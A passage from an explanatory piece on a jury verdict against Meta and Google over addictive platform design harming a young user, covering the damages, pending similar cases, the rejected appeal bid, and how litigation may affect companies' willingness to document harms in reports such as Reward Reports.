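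The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. The sum is trivial for either company, but more than 1,500 similar cases were waiting, and the same award in each would total at least $9 billion. Both companies denied the claims and said they would appeal. In June a judge rejected their requests to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Duffy wrote in March that the first trials brought by school districts and state attorneys general were due later in the year.

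One jury's verdict about one person doesn't show how often feeds cause such harm, and the case concerned the platforms' whole design, including notifications, as well as their ranking. The verdict does give companies a financial reason to investigate harm to young users, but it may also discourage them from writing down what they find, because the plaintiff's lawyers used Meta's internal documents as evidence. A candid Reward Report could become evidence too, although a company that had recorded a risk and acted on it would be easier to defend than one that had recorded it and done nothing.
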